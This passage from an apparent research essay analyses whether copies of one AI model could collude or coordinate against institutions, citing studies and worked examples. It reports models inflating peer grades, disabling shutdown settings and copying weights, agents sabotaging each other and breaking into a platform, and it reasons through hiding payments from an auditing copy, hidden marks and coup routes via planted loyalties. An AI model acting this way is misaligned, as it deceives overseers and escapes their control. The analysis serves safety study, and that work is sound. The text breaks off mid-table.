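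*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that models evaluating CVs favoured versions they had written over versions written by people or other models, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the evaluating model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own text cut the bias by more than half.

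That remedy fits an earlier result. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries and found that self-preference rose along with recognition. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models gave higher scores than people did to text the models found predictable, whether or not they had written it. A model's own sentences are among the most predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text could explain much of the self-preference without anything like loyalty. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the findings may not hold for the agents that offices use now.

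Even the lower figure would change a shortlist. Suppose half the applicants for a post write their CVs with the evaluator's model, the other half write their own, and both groups are equally good. With a 23% advantage, the first group takes about 55% of the places on the shortlist. With a 60% advantage it takes about 62%, and if a second round of written tests gives the same advantage, its share rises to 72%. This would happen without any copy planning it, and each individual choice would be easy to defend.

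Contracts could shift in the same way. Bidders who draft their proposals with the same model the purchasing office uses would win slightly more often, and their competitors would notice and buy access too. Once every bidder used the model, none would have an advantage, but the developer would have gained a market of customers who are afraid to stop using it.

Still, preferring certain prose is not the same as controlling an institution. Someone who used a model to polish a CV may still criticize it once hired. The recruitment bias would add to anyone's power only if it also selected for a lasting trait, such as willingness to accept automated advice. The contracts example comes closer to control, because a supplier's choice of model can shape its business for years. None of these experiments followed an office long enough to show whether control shifted.

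### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. (Kulveit also worked on the *AI–AI bias* study.) It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. Votes and consumer choices also give people influence, but these are easier to ignore when nobody depends on the people who make them.

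If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse may fall behind. A state that draws most of its revenue from automated industry has less need to please its citizens. If AI also replaces soldiers, coup leaders no longer have to persuade an army that might have hesitated. As people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another, for instance when rich automated firms pay for the lobbying that shapes the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently even without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any AI system seeking power.

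A strong objection is that people would foresee the loss of control. If AI advisers are honest and follow instructions, citizens and owners can ask them whether a policy would cause them to lose control and how to prevent it. The argument therefore holds only if people don't ask, or if they understand the danger but can't act together. The second possibility is realistic, since competing firms and countries often fail to restrain themselves, but it is a problem of human coordination, for which treaties and laws are familiar though imperfect remedies.

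Another objection is that as long as AI systems obey their owners, the power that most people lose will go to those owners. That would concentrate power in fewer human hands, which is bad for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Defenders of the argument can answer that owners who rely on AI for every judgement may come to resemble Michels's party members, who were formally in charge but depended on summaries.

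People would also keep their legal rights, including the right to vote, to own companies and to switch machines off. Those rights are valuable, but the Interior Department's history suggests that formal authority is of little use to an institution that lacks the knowledge and support to exercise it. Much therefore depends on whether people can still work without the agents, or at least check them, while the agents have taken over only part of the work. An office can measure this by having staff complete a sample of cases without AI each year and recording how many they get right.

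## Would copies of one model want the same thing?

To scheme together deliberately, copies of one model would need to want the same result or at least have a reason to help each other. Sharing weights guarantees neither, because each copy has its own instructions. Without such a scheme, an institution can still lose control gradually to agents that have no common aim.

### Identical goals can conflict

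If two copies each have the goal "my task succeeds", they have different aims, because "my" refers to a different task in each copy. A budget copy that succeeds by cutting spending and a purchasing copy that succeeds by getting a good bid funded may end up as opponents. A goal such as "AI systems hold more responsibility" doesn't depend on who has it, so a copy with that goal would count another copy's success as progress. Offices mostly give their agents goals like "my task succeeds".

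*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes what happened when copies of one model had conflicting goals. Researchers told three copies to rewrite the same piece of Python software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

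Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They retaliated by disabling each other's accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguising their own code as another agent's. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one copy locking the others out or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

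Those truces had mixed results for the copies' users. In many of the successful episodes, the copies removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions, so two of the three users lost out. The copies reached a settlement without sharing an aim. One was still pursuing its own task and looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

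### An aim that comes from training

Copies of one model could get a common aim from training, from a person who plants it, or from one copy that develops it because of its situation and passes it to others. Training has the widest effect because it shapes every copy before anyone at an institution writes a prompt. A developer can therefore test any copy for a preference that came from training, but the test has to resemble the situations in which the preference matters.

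The best-known candidate for such a preference is a tendency to protect other AI agents. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another agent being shut down. In one scenario, a model had to clear a server that was about to close and move only files updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights were in a file from 2024, so following the instruction meant losing them. In another scenario, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which was bad enough to get that agent retired.

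All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for example by inflating its grade, switching off the shutdown setting or copying its weights to another server. They did so more often when records showed a good working relationship, at rates of up to 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

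*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, supports the result but weakens the most alarming interpretation of it. Five of the models mostly showed the same trend over 50 runs per condition, although the rates for one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. In one family of models, the larger versions tended to show less of the behaviour.

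The models therefore seem reluctant to harm human and AI colleagues alike, which is different from loyalty to AI. In the five offices, an auditor's copy with this tendency might rate the recruitment copy too highly, which would weaken a check, but a budget copy might also resist replacing staff with automated services. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, and principals can deal with an open refusal far more easily than with a false grade.

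### An aim that somebody plants

Someone with access to a model's training could make every copy loyal to them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They begin by noting that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, any of whom can refuse.

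Advanced AI could do the work for which a coup leader now needs human supporters. If the AI obeyed one person, that person would not have to win supporters before a coup or keep them afterwards. Strikes would achieve little because AI could take over the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could reach that position:

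- **Open loyalty.** Leaders may get AI staff that obey them in particular. For example, an army might buy robots in a hurry during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some cases the robots would then carry out illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company, having replaced its engineers with obedient AI, could tell those systems to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. That generation would build the loyalty into its successors, until a government put one of them in charge of weapons. No other human would need to know.
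- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons. They might need to control only part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces could not intervene.

The three can reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a loyalty that weaker systems can't detect, or to plan which loyal systems to install in the army.

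Loyal AI staff would reduce almost all of the coordination problems that human plotters face. A leader with such staff would not need to find partners or make promises. The leader might be the only person who could leak the plot, and AI staff trained to obey would not need a broadcast declaring victory to convince them.

The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack, and the first two routes also need governments or armies to rely on it. Forethought stressed in April 2025 that AI at the time was far from capable enough. Copies that only draft budgets and score bids could not carry out such a coup, however loyal, but they could spend years favouring the companies or allies of whoever planted their loyalty.

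Someone who plants a secret loyalty in an AI would also have trouble trusting the result. If he can hide a loyalty from every auditor, a rival or a foreign intelligence service may be able to plant a different one without his knowledge. Forethought warns that AI with hidden aims of its own might help a coup succeed and then take power from the person who led it. Researchers have already shown that the basic technique works by building "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but keeping one exact loyalty intact through several generations of models would be much harder.

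### An aim that spreads from copy to copy

Copies can also acquire an aim after an institution deploys them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after building an unapproved message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents used attack methods that others had posted on the board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

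Copies can come to share an aim of this kind through the text they read, without any change to their weights. Suppose one copy gets stuck and writes that the way forward is to break into a certain server. A second copy that reads this now has a plan and a sign that someone else approves of it. A message that persuades one copy has a good chance of persuading others in the same position, whereas a human recruiter has to find a different argument for each colleague.

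The aim is also easier to remove than one that comes from training. It disappears when the run ends, unless the copies have saved it, and it can't spread to copies that can't read the message. The copies in the five offices would be hard to reach with such a message, because their instructions and files have little in common and nobody has connected them.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

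Copies without a common aim might still help each other if each expected to benefit. Suppose the purchasing copy and the auditor's copy can each cover for the other's mistakes or report them. A copy that reports improves its own record but makes trouble for the other. The numbers below show how well each copy does at its own task, with the purchasing copy's number first.

| | Auditor's copy covers | Auditor's copy reports |
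|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing copy covers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Purchasing copy reports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In game theory terms, a copy cooperates when it covers and defects when it reports, although here the principals would much prefer the copies to defect. If the auditor's copy covers, the purchasing copy gets 5 by reporting and 3 by covering. If the auditor's copy reports, the purchasing copy gets 1 by reporting and 0 by covering. Reporting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the auditor's copy, so both report and get 1, although both would have got 3 by covering.

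The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that players who are sufficiently alike should cooperate. If both reason equally well about the same problem, they will reach the same answer, so either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. But when he put a dilemma of this kind to 20 acquaintances, 14 defected.

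Copies may be alike enough for the argument to matter, and the match does not have to be perfect. Suppose a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and thinks they will choose the same way with probability *p*. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when they match and 0 when they don't, which is 3*p* on average. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, which is *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better if

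3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, if *p* > 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its choice causes. Two copies may choose alike because they have the same weights, but the purchasing copy's decision doesn't affect what the auditing copy does. If the auditing copy cooperates with some fixed probability *q*, the purchasing copy expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting is always better, by 1 + *q*. Causal theorists accept that pairs of cooperators do better than pairs of defectors, but they hold that one copy's cooperation is only evidence of the other's, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm and holding up the needle wouldn't prevent it.

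Defenders of cooperation answer that a barometer is a poor comparison for an exact copy. Two machines that run the same computation on the same input are, in a sense, making one decision in two places. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this idea as functional decision theory. The argument is most convincing for programs that always give the same output for the same input. Copies in different offices read different files, and their outputs usually include some randomness, so their choices are less closely linked.

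Programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate by proving what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. They can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that such a proof exists. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it defects whenever it lacks a proof. But nobody knows how to prove such things about the weights of a large language model, so copies inside institutions would have to rely on what they expect each other to do.

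### Models that learn they are facing something similar

How models reason in practice matters more here than which theory is right. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time.

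Six of the models defected when the stated similarity was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to follow the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at higher levels. In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed to maximise their own points, cooperating because they expected to score more that way, and seldom mentioned the joint total.

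These results don't test the 5/7 threshold, because the payoffs were different and the models often assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. On that assumption, cooperating in the game between the two offices is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if *p*, the chance of matching, is above one third. Copies could agree about how similar they are and still disagree about whether to cooperate, if they make different assumptions about a player who doesn't match.

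Models could also be wrong about how similar they are. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity figure came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, which are unrelated to how the models make decisions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the figure was high. Someone who wanted agents to collude might only need to tell them they were alike. The tendency may also grow as models become more capable, since Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning.

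The label had a less predictable effect in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025). Four models played a public goods game, in which each player receives 10 points a round and may put some into a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does best by giving nothing. The researchers told the models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In some games they also told the models to pursue the common good, in others to pursue their own score, and in others they gave them only the rules.

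The first study ran 100 games of 20 rounds for each combination of instructions. Telling a model that it was playing itself changed its contributions by up to 4 points. When told this, three of the four models gave less if instructed to serve the common good and more if instructed to be selfish. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name, the effects shrank, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally gave less to a supposed copy.

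In both of those studies, the opponent was always a different model, not a copy as claimed. A third study used four real copies and 50 games per condition. When instructed to serve the common good, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing itself. When instructed to be selfish, Qwen3 also gave more and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that the other players are copies affects some models, but it doesn't reliably make them cooperate.

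Models also differ widely in how often they cooperate, even when nobody tells them that their opponent is similar to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-round dilemmas. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The nine most capable models faced only opponents with fixed strategies, so their figures don't show how they would treat a copy. But if five offices upgraded to a new version of their shared model, they could unintentionally change how willing all their copies are to cooperate.

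Self-interest can also be enough for a secret alliance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a private channel or private hints to share with one partner in a competitive game. The offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players, and ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, but both often accepted the same tools when the offer did not describe them as unfair. The possible partners were different models, so these alliances did not require shared weights or a shared aim.

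### Do copies leave the work to each other?

A copy that cares only about a shared result has no reason to prefer that another copy take the risk. It would hold back only if its effort would be wasted or its loss would harm the plan. Copies that care about their own tasks face the free-riding problem that Olson described, in which each has a reason to leave the shared work to the others.

Evidential reasoning could solve that problem even in a large group. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 and *n* players, a player who gives one point gets back only 1.6/*n*, which is 0.4 in a group of four and 0.016 in a group of a hundred. Now suppose a copy thinks that if it gives a point, each of the others will do the same with probability *b*, and will otherwise give nothing. Giving is worthwhile if

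(1.6/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*b*) > 1.

For four copies, *b* must be above 50%. For a hundred, it must be above about 62%, and it never has to exceed 62.5%, however large the group. Group size would therefore hardly matter for copies that were similar enough and reasoned in this way, though it is a serious obstacle for people who decide independently.

The models Kundu and colleagues tested fell short of this. The theoretical threshold was 50% in both their two-player dilemma and their three-player public goods game, but cooperation was much harder to achieve in the three-player game.

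Older experiments suggested that more reasoning leads to more free riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that all-GPT-4o groups earned more than all-o1 groups. o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on GPT-4o's contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across seven families of models. Those models are now old, and Affonso's figures show that such tendencies change quickly.

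Similarity can even make free riding worse, because no copy behaves differently from the rest. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity each kept resubmitting requests to get their own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Hofstadter was right that similar players tend to make the same choice, but that choice can be the worse one. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, even though they could send each other messages.

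In the incidents of 2026, by contrast, some agents sacrificed their own runs to help others. Free riding among copies therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on whether each copy treats the result as its own or the group's. None of these experiments gave copies with different principals a chance to gain lasting control of an institution, so nobody has measured how much one copy would risk for another in that situation.

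## What does coordination without communication require?

Copies that want the same result still have to choose actions that fit together. If they can't communicate, each copy must either predict what the others will do or be so similar to them that they all make the same choice by default.

The economist Thomas Schelling examined the human version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station has no great advantage over many other places, but it is a focal point because each person can expect the other to think of it.

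An option can stand out for many reasons. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, which are at the ends or in the middle of the range. In other games they pick the odd one out.

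Focal points work best when the players don't mind which option they match on. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, labels guide people very effectively when every way of matching gives everyone the same payoff. But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) reported that even a tiny difference in payoffs can cause large coordination failures. Payoffs often differ between copies in different offices, such as when the copy in the budget office must cut spending and the copy in purchasing needs money for a bid.

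### Three reasons to say heads

Suppose two strangers win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". People do well at this game by saying heads. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out, or be salient:

- **Primary salience:** heads comes to mind first, so a player would say it even without a prize for matching.
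- **Secondary salience:** a player says heads because she expects it to come to the other player's mind first, whatever she would have said herself.
- **Schelling salience:** a player looks for a rule that would lead both of them to a single answer, such as "take the side that people always name first".

Primary salience produces mere similarity, and the other two produce tacit coordination.

With a coin, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Mehta and colleagues compared people who just gave an answer with people who were trying to match a partner. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 16 language models. When asked for any positive number, the models answered 1 only 5.8% of the time, but they did so 78.8% of the time when rewarded for matching. The models rarely pick 1 by default, but it is the first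 positive number, and a rule of picking the first allows only one answer.

### Precedent and convention

An option can also stand out because people have chosen it before. The philosopher David Lewis made precedent central to his account in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, two people are cut off in the middle of a telephone call. To reconnect, one must ring back while the other waits, because if both ring, both find the line busy. If the original caller happens to ring back the first time and it works, both remember this and expect the same next time. After enough repetitions they have a convention, which is a regular way of acting that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces many of the main ideas in this theory to the eighteenth-century philosopher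 David Hume.

No new situation is exactly like an old one, so people can coordinate by precedent only if they agree on what counts as similar. *Salience as an emergent property* (Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui, 2012) models people who choose actions resembling those that worked in similar cases. In this model, conventions tend to form around the similarities that people perceive most reliably. Copies of one AI system should have an advantage because they are likely to notice the same similarities.

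Copies can follow precedent without memory if they can read what earlier copies did. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Albore and Garcia (2026) studied agents that each ran for about an hour on a public wiki and remembered nothing afterwards, but could see what others had written.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested the effect of precedent directly. In their game, copies of one model take a quiz, and each copy's private notes contain only some of the answers. The copies share a wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so one copy can read another's page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers. When only two copies of Gemma 3 27B played, copies that had first looked for an answer posted their own next answer 20% of the time. When the researchers let such pairs read a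 real page from a game with 64 copies, the figure rose to 63%.

An office archive could have a similar effect. A copy working on the budget that reads five years of drafts, all written by earlier copies, will see how they treated automated services and may do the same.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the probability that two agents choosing independently give the same answer. If the first agent picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the second picks it with probability *qᵢ*, the agreement rate is

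*A* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *pₙqₙ* = Σ *pᵢqᵢ*.

Two copies given the same input have the same probability of giving each answer, so their agreement rate is the sum of the squares of those probabilities. In the first round of Tan and colleagues' game, Gemma's copies chose one page title 76% of the time and another 24%, so their agreement rate was 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. Researchers can't read these probabilities directly from a model, so they sample answers and count the pairs that match. If 40 of 50 answers are "Paris" and ten are "London", about 67% of the possible pairs match.

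The agreement rate depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and trivial details can change it. Another model in the same game, Qwen3-8B, chose its most common title 46.5% of the time with the usual notes and 61.5% of the time after Tan and colleagues deleted one irrelevant figure from the notes.

Copies may also rely on a cue that the others can't see. In Aharon and colleagues' tests, the model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then just took the first option. That works if every copy sees the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled them. Copies in government could have the same problem if one office lists suppliers alphabetically and another by date.

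Now suppose two copies have identical inputs and always give the same output for the same input. One option then has probability 1, so the copies always agree. As Ballestero and colleagues point out, such agents always succeed when they need to match and always fail when they need to differ. Suppose both copies win a prize if they name different cities. One copy expects the other to say Paris, so it picks Reykjavik. The other copy reasons the same way and also picks Reykjavik, and further reasoning doesn't help because it is also the same in both copies.

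Two copies that want to make different choices need either different inputs or some randomness. A serial number in each prompt would work if both copies knew a rule for using it. If each copy instead chooses at random from *n* equally likely options, they will differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 50% for two options and 80% for five.

When copies fail to make different choices, the people who use them can end up worse off. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same documents, the share falls to 69%, because both firms overrate the same applicants.

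### When one match is enough, and when all must match

Having more copies makes some joint tasks easier and others harder. Suppose a copy needs help from any one of *h* others, and each of them independently does the right thing with probability *p*. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*.

With *p* = 0.2, this probability is 20% with one potential partner, 59% with four and 83% with eight. A large group will usually succeed even if each copy is quite unreliable.

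A task that requires every copy to make the same choice becomes harder as the group grows. If each copy independently picks the favourite option with probability 0.76, as Gemma's copies did with their page title, all of them pick it 58% of the time in a group of two, 25% in a group of five, and about 6% in a group of ten. For ten copies to have an even chance of all picking the favourite, each would have to pick it about 93% of the time.

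| Number of copies | At least one helps (each with probability 0.2) | All pick the favourite (each with probability 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 6% |

Many tasks fall between these extremes. If three of five copies are enough and each picks the favourite with probability 0.76, the chance of success is 91%. A slow shift in spending has no threshold. If five copies each move a little money towards automated services and one stops, the shift becomes smaller but continues.

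The first formula is too optimistic if some copies are harder to help than others. In Tan and colleagues' game, a Qwen3-8B copy that lacked an answer got it from the wiki 21% of the time when one other copy had it. With eight such copies, the formula predicts 85%, but the actual rate was 58%. Some copies looked under titles that hardly any others used, so extra partners helped them little. When the researchers applied the formula to each copy separately and averaged the results, they predicted 56%.

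Correlation between the potential helpers also lowers the chance of getting help when one helper is enough. If all eight always do the same thing, that chance stays at 20%, as if there were only one. Correlation improves the chance of success when all of them must make the same choice.

A copy that approaches many others runs the same risk of exposure as a human plotter with many recruits. If it leaves a hint for eight reviewing copies and each has a 5% chance of telling a human, the chance that at least one will is 34%.

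### Knowing about the others, timing and roles

Coordination that depends on expectations requires a copy to know or suspect that other copies exist and are in a position to help. Suppose the purchasing copy thinks that a copy of itself would let a bad bid pass 90% of the time, while any other auditor would do so 10% of the time. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditor uses the same model, it should expect the bid to pass only 34% of the time, so an agent that would lose its job after a failure should not take the risk.

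Knowing about the other copies matters less when they would all make the same choice anyway. Tan and colleagues told their copies only that "anyone taking this quiz" could edit the wiki, and many still ended up on the same pages. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing against an identical copy and others that they were playing against a person. The models wrote about the other player in their reasoning, but their choices changed little.

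Some plans also need a common signal for when to act. An office agent usually runs when a person or another program starts it, and it may have no information about when copies elsewhere are running. If five copies each picked a month at random, they would all pick the same one about once in 21,000 attempts. Public events make this much easier. The end of the financial year, an election or the arrival of a new minister can appear in the files of all five offices, and any of these could serve as a focal point for timing.

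Dividing the work is harder, because the copies have to do different things. Five copies that choose at random among five necessary tasks cover all of them only 3.8% of the time. If they have the same inputs and no randomness, they will all choose the same task. Lewis's telephone users solved this problem because one of them had made the original call and both knew which one. Job titles could help the copies in the same way. Each copy could work out a plan for all five offices and then carry out its own office's part. But the copies would all have to arrive at the same plan, which would require similar information about what each office can do.

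### Why it matters what others know

A copy may know that the time to act has come and still hold back because it doubts that the others know. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players who fall only slightly short of common knowledge can behave very differently from players who have it. The version below uses names and probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with simpler payoffs.

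Lizzi and Joanna can each play safe and get 0, or take a risk. On an ordinary day, anyone who takes the risk loses 4. On a good day, each gains 2 if both take the risk, but anyone who takes it alone loses 4. Each day has a 51% chance of being ordinary, and only Lizzi can see what kind of day it is. On a good day, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, Joanna's automatically confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player can see only how many emails her own computer has sent.

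1. On an ordinary day, Lizzi plays safe.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, no email has reached it. Either the day is ordinary (51%) or it is good and Lizzi's first email got lost (0.49%). The day is about 99% likely to be ordinary, so Joanna plays safe.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one email, either that email or Joanna's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the reply could get lost only if the first email arrived. So Joanna has probably received nothing and will play safe. If Lizzi took the risk, she would lose at least 1 on average, so she plays safe too.
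4. If Joanna's computer has sent exactly one email, she goes through the same calculation about Lizzi and also plays safe.

The same argument applies to any number of emails. Even after 50 confirmations each, when both players know that the day is good and that the other knows it, neither takes the risk.

This argument depends on several assumptions, so it does not prove that agents with unreliable channels can never coordinate on anything risky. One assumption is that the loss from acting alone is at least as large as the gain from acting together. If Lizzi would lose only 1 by acting alone, the argument would fail at the third step. Another is that each player is certain that the other reasons perfectly. Real people rarely follow such a chain for 50 steps, and a player who expects the other to act after a few confirmations has good reason to act as well. However, *Faulty Communication*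 found that the result still holds with more realistic timing and can apply to more than two players.

Coordination also depends on how the news arrives. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator emails each of them separately on a good day, and each email has a 1% chance of getting lost. A player who receives one can be 99% sure that the other has too. She needs to be only two-thirds sure that the other will act to justify the risk, so both can act whenever they receive an email. A radio broadcast during a coup similarly assures each officer that the others have probably heard the same news.

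Shared weights can help a copy predict how another copy would reason, but not what it has read. A purchasing copy that discovers a faulty contract can't know whether the auditor's copy has seen it. A published budget or a government-wide instruction that goes into every prompt would be closer to the mediator's email, because it could give all five copies the same information and let each expect the others to have it.

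### What the five offices would need

The harmful patterns in the five offices differ greatly in how much coordination they require.

| Pattern | What the copies would need |
|---|---|
| Every copy gives slightly more work to automated services | The same leaning |
| The auditor's copy misses the fault that the purchasing copy missed | The same blind spot |
| The purchasing copy hides a payment where the auditor's copy won't look | A motive in one copy, and good reason to think the auditor uses the same model |
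| The auditor's copy deliberately protects one faulty contract | A motive in the auditor's copy, and a private fact: which contract to protect |
| All five copies block payments and lock officials out on the same day | A shared aim, separate roles, a common signal and confidence that the others will act |

The slow transfer of work to automated services has the fewest requirements. No copy has to know about the others, and they can act months apart.

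A single badly behaved copy can hide a payment. The purchasing copy can work out which invoices it would check as the auditor and put the payment among the others. The auditor's copy can be honest and still miss it, because it chooses invoices the way the purchasing copy predicted. The auditor could make its choices unpredictable by using a separate program to draw invoices at random. If it drew 40 out of 400, it would miss a single hidden payment 90% of the time, but if there were ten, it would miss all of them only about 34% of the time.

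Protecting a particular contract is much harder without messages. The purchasing copy may know that one supplier has falsified a safety test, but the auditor's copy sees only an ordinary file. If the auditor's copy were lenient with every contract in the hope of protecting the right one, its reports would look unusually mild and a human might notice. The purchasing copy could instead mark the file in a way that the auditor's copy would notice but people would not. That would be a hidden message, and both copies would have to think of the same mark.

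Locking officials out would require nearly all the copies to act at once. If each copy independently had a 76% chance of choosing the right plan, all five would choose it only about a quarter of the time, and they would still need to act on the same day. A copy that acted alone would expose itself and gain nothing, so it would have the same reason as Lizzi to play safe. Someone who planted a secret loyalty could coordinate the copies during training by giving the model a date or public event to wait for and a task for each kind of office. But that person would have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which offices would use the model and what access each would give it.

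## How well do copies coordinate in experiments?

In experiments, copies of one model give the same answer far more often than people do, even when they have no reason to match. They are worse than people at giving different answers, and a small difference in what two copies read can eliminate their advantage at matching.

### Matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name one example of each of 12 things, including a city, a colour, a disease and a professional athlete. They gave no list of options, because its order could have made one answer stand out. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third group earned it for giving a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models were only told that matching or differing would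 bring a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, with no memory of its earlier answers.

The table shows how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer.

| | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
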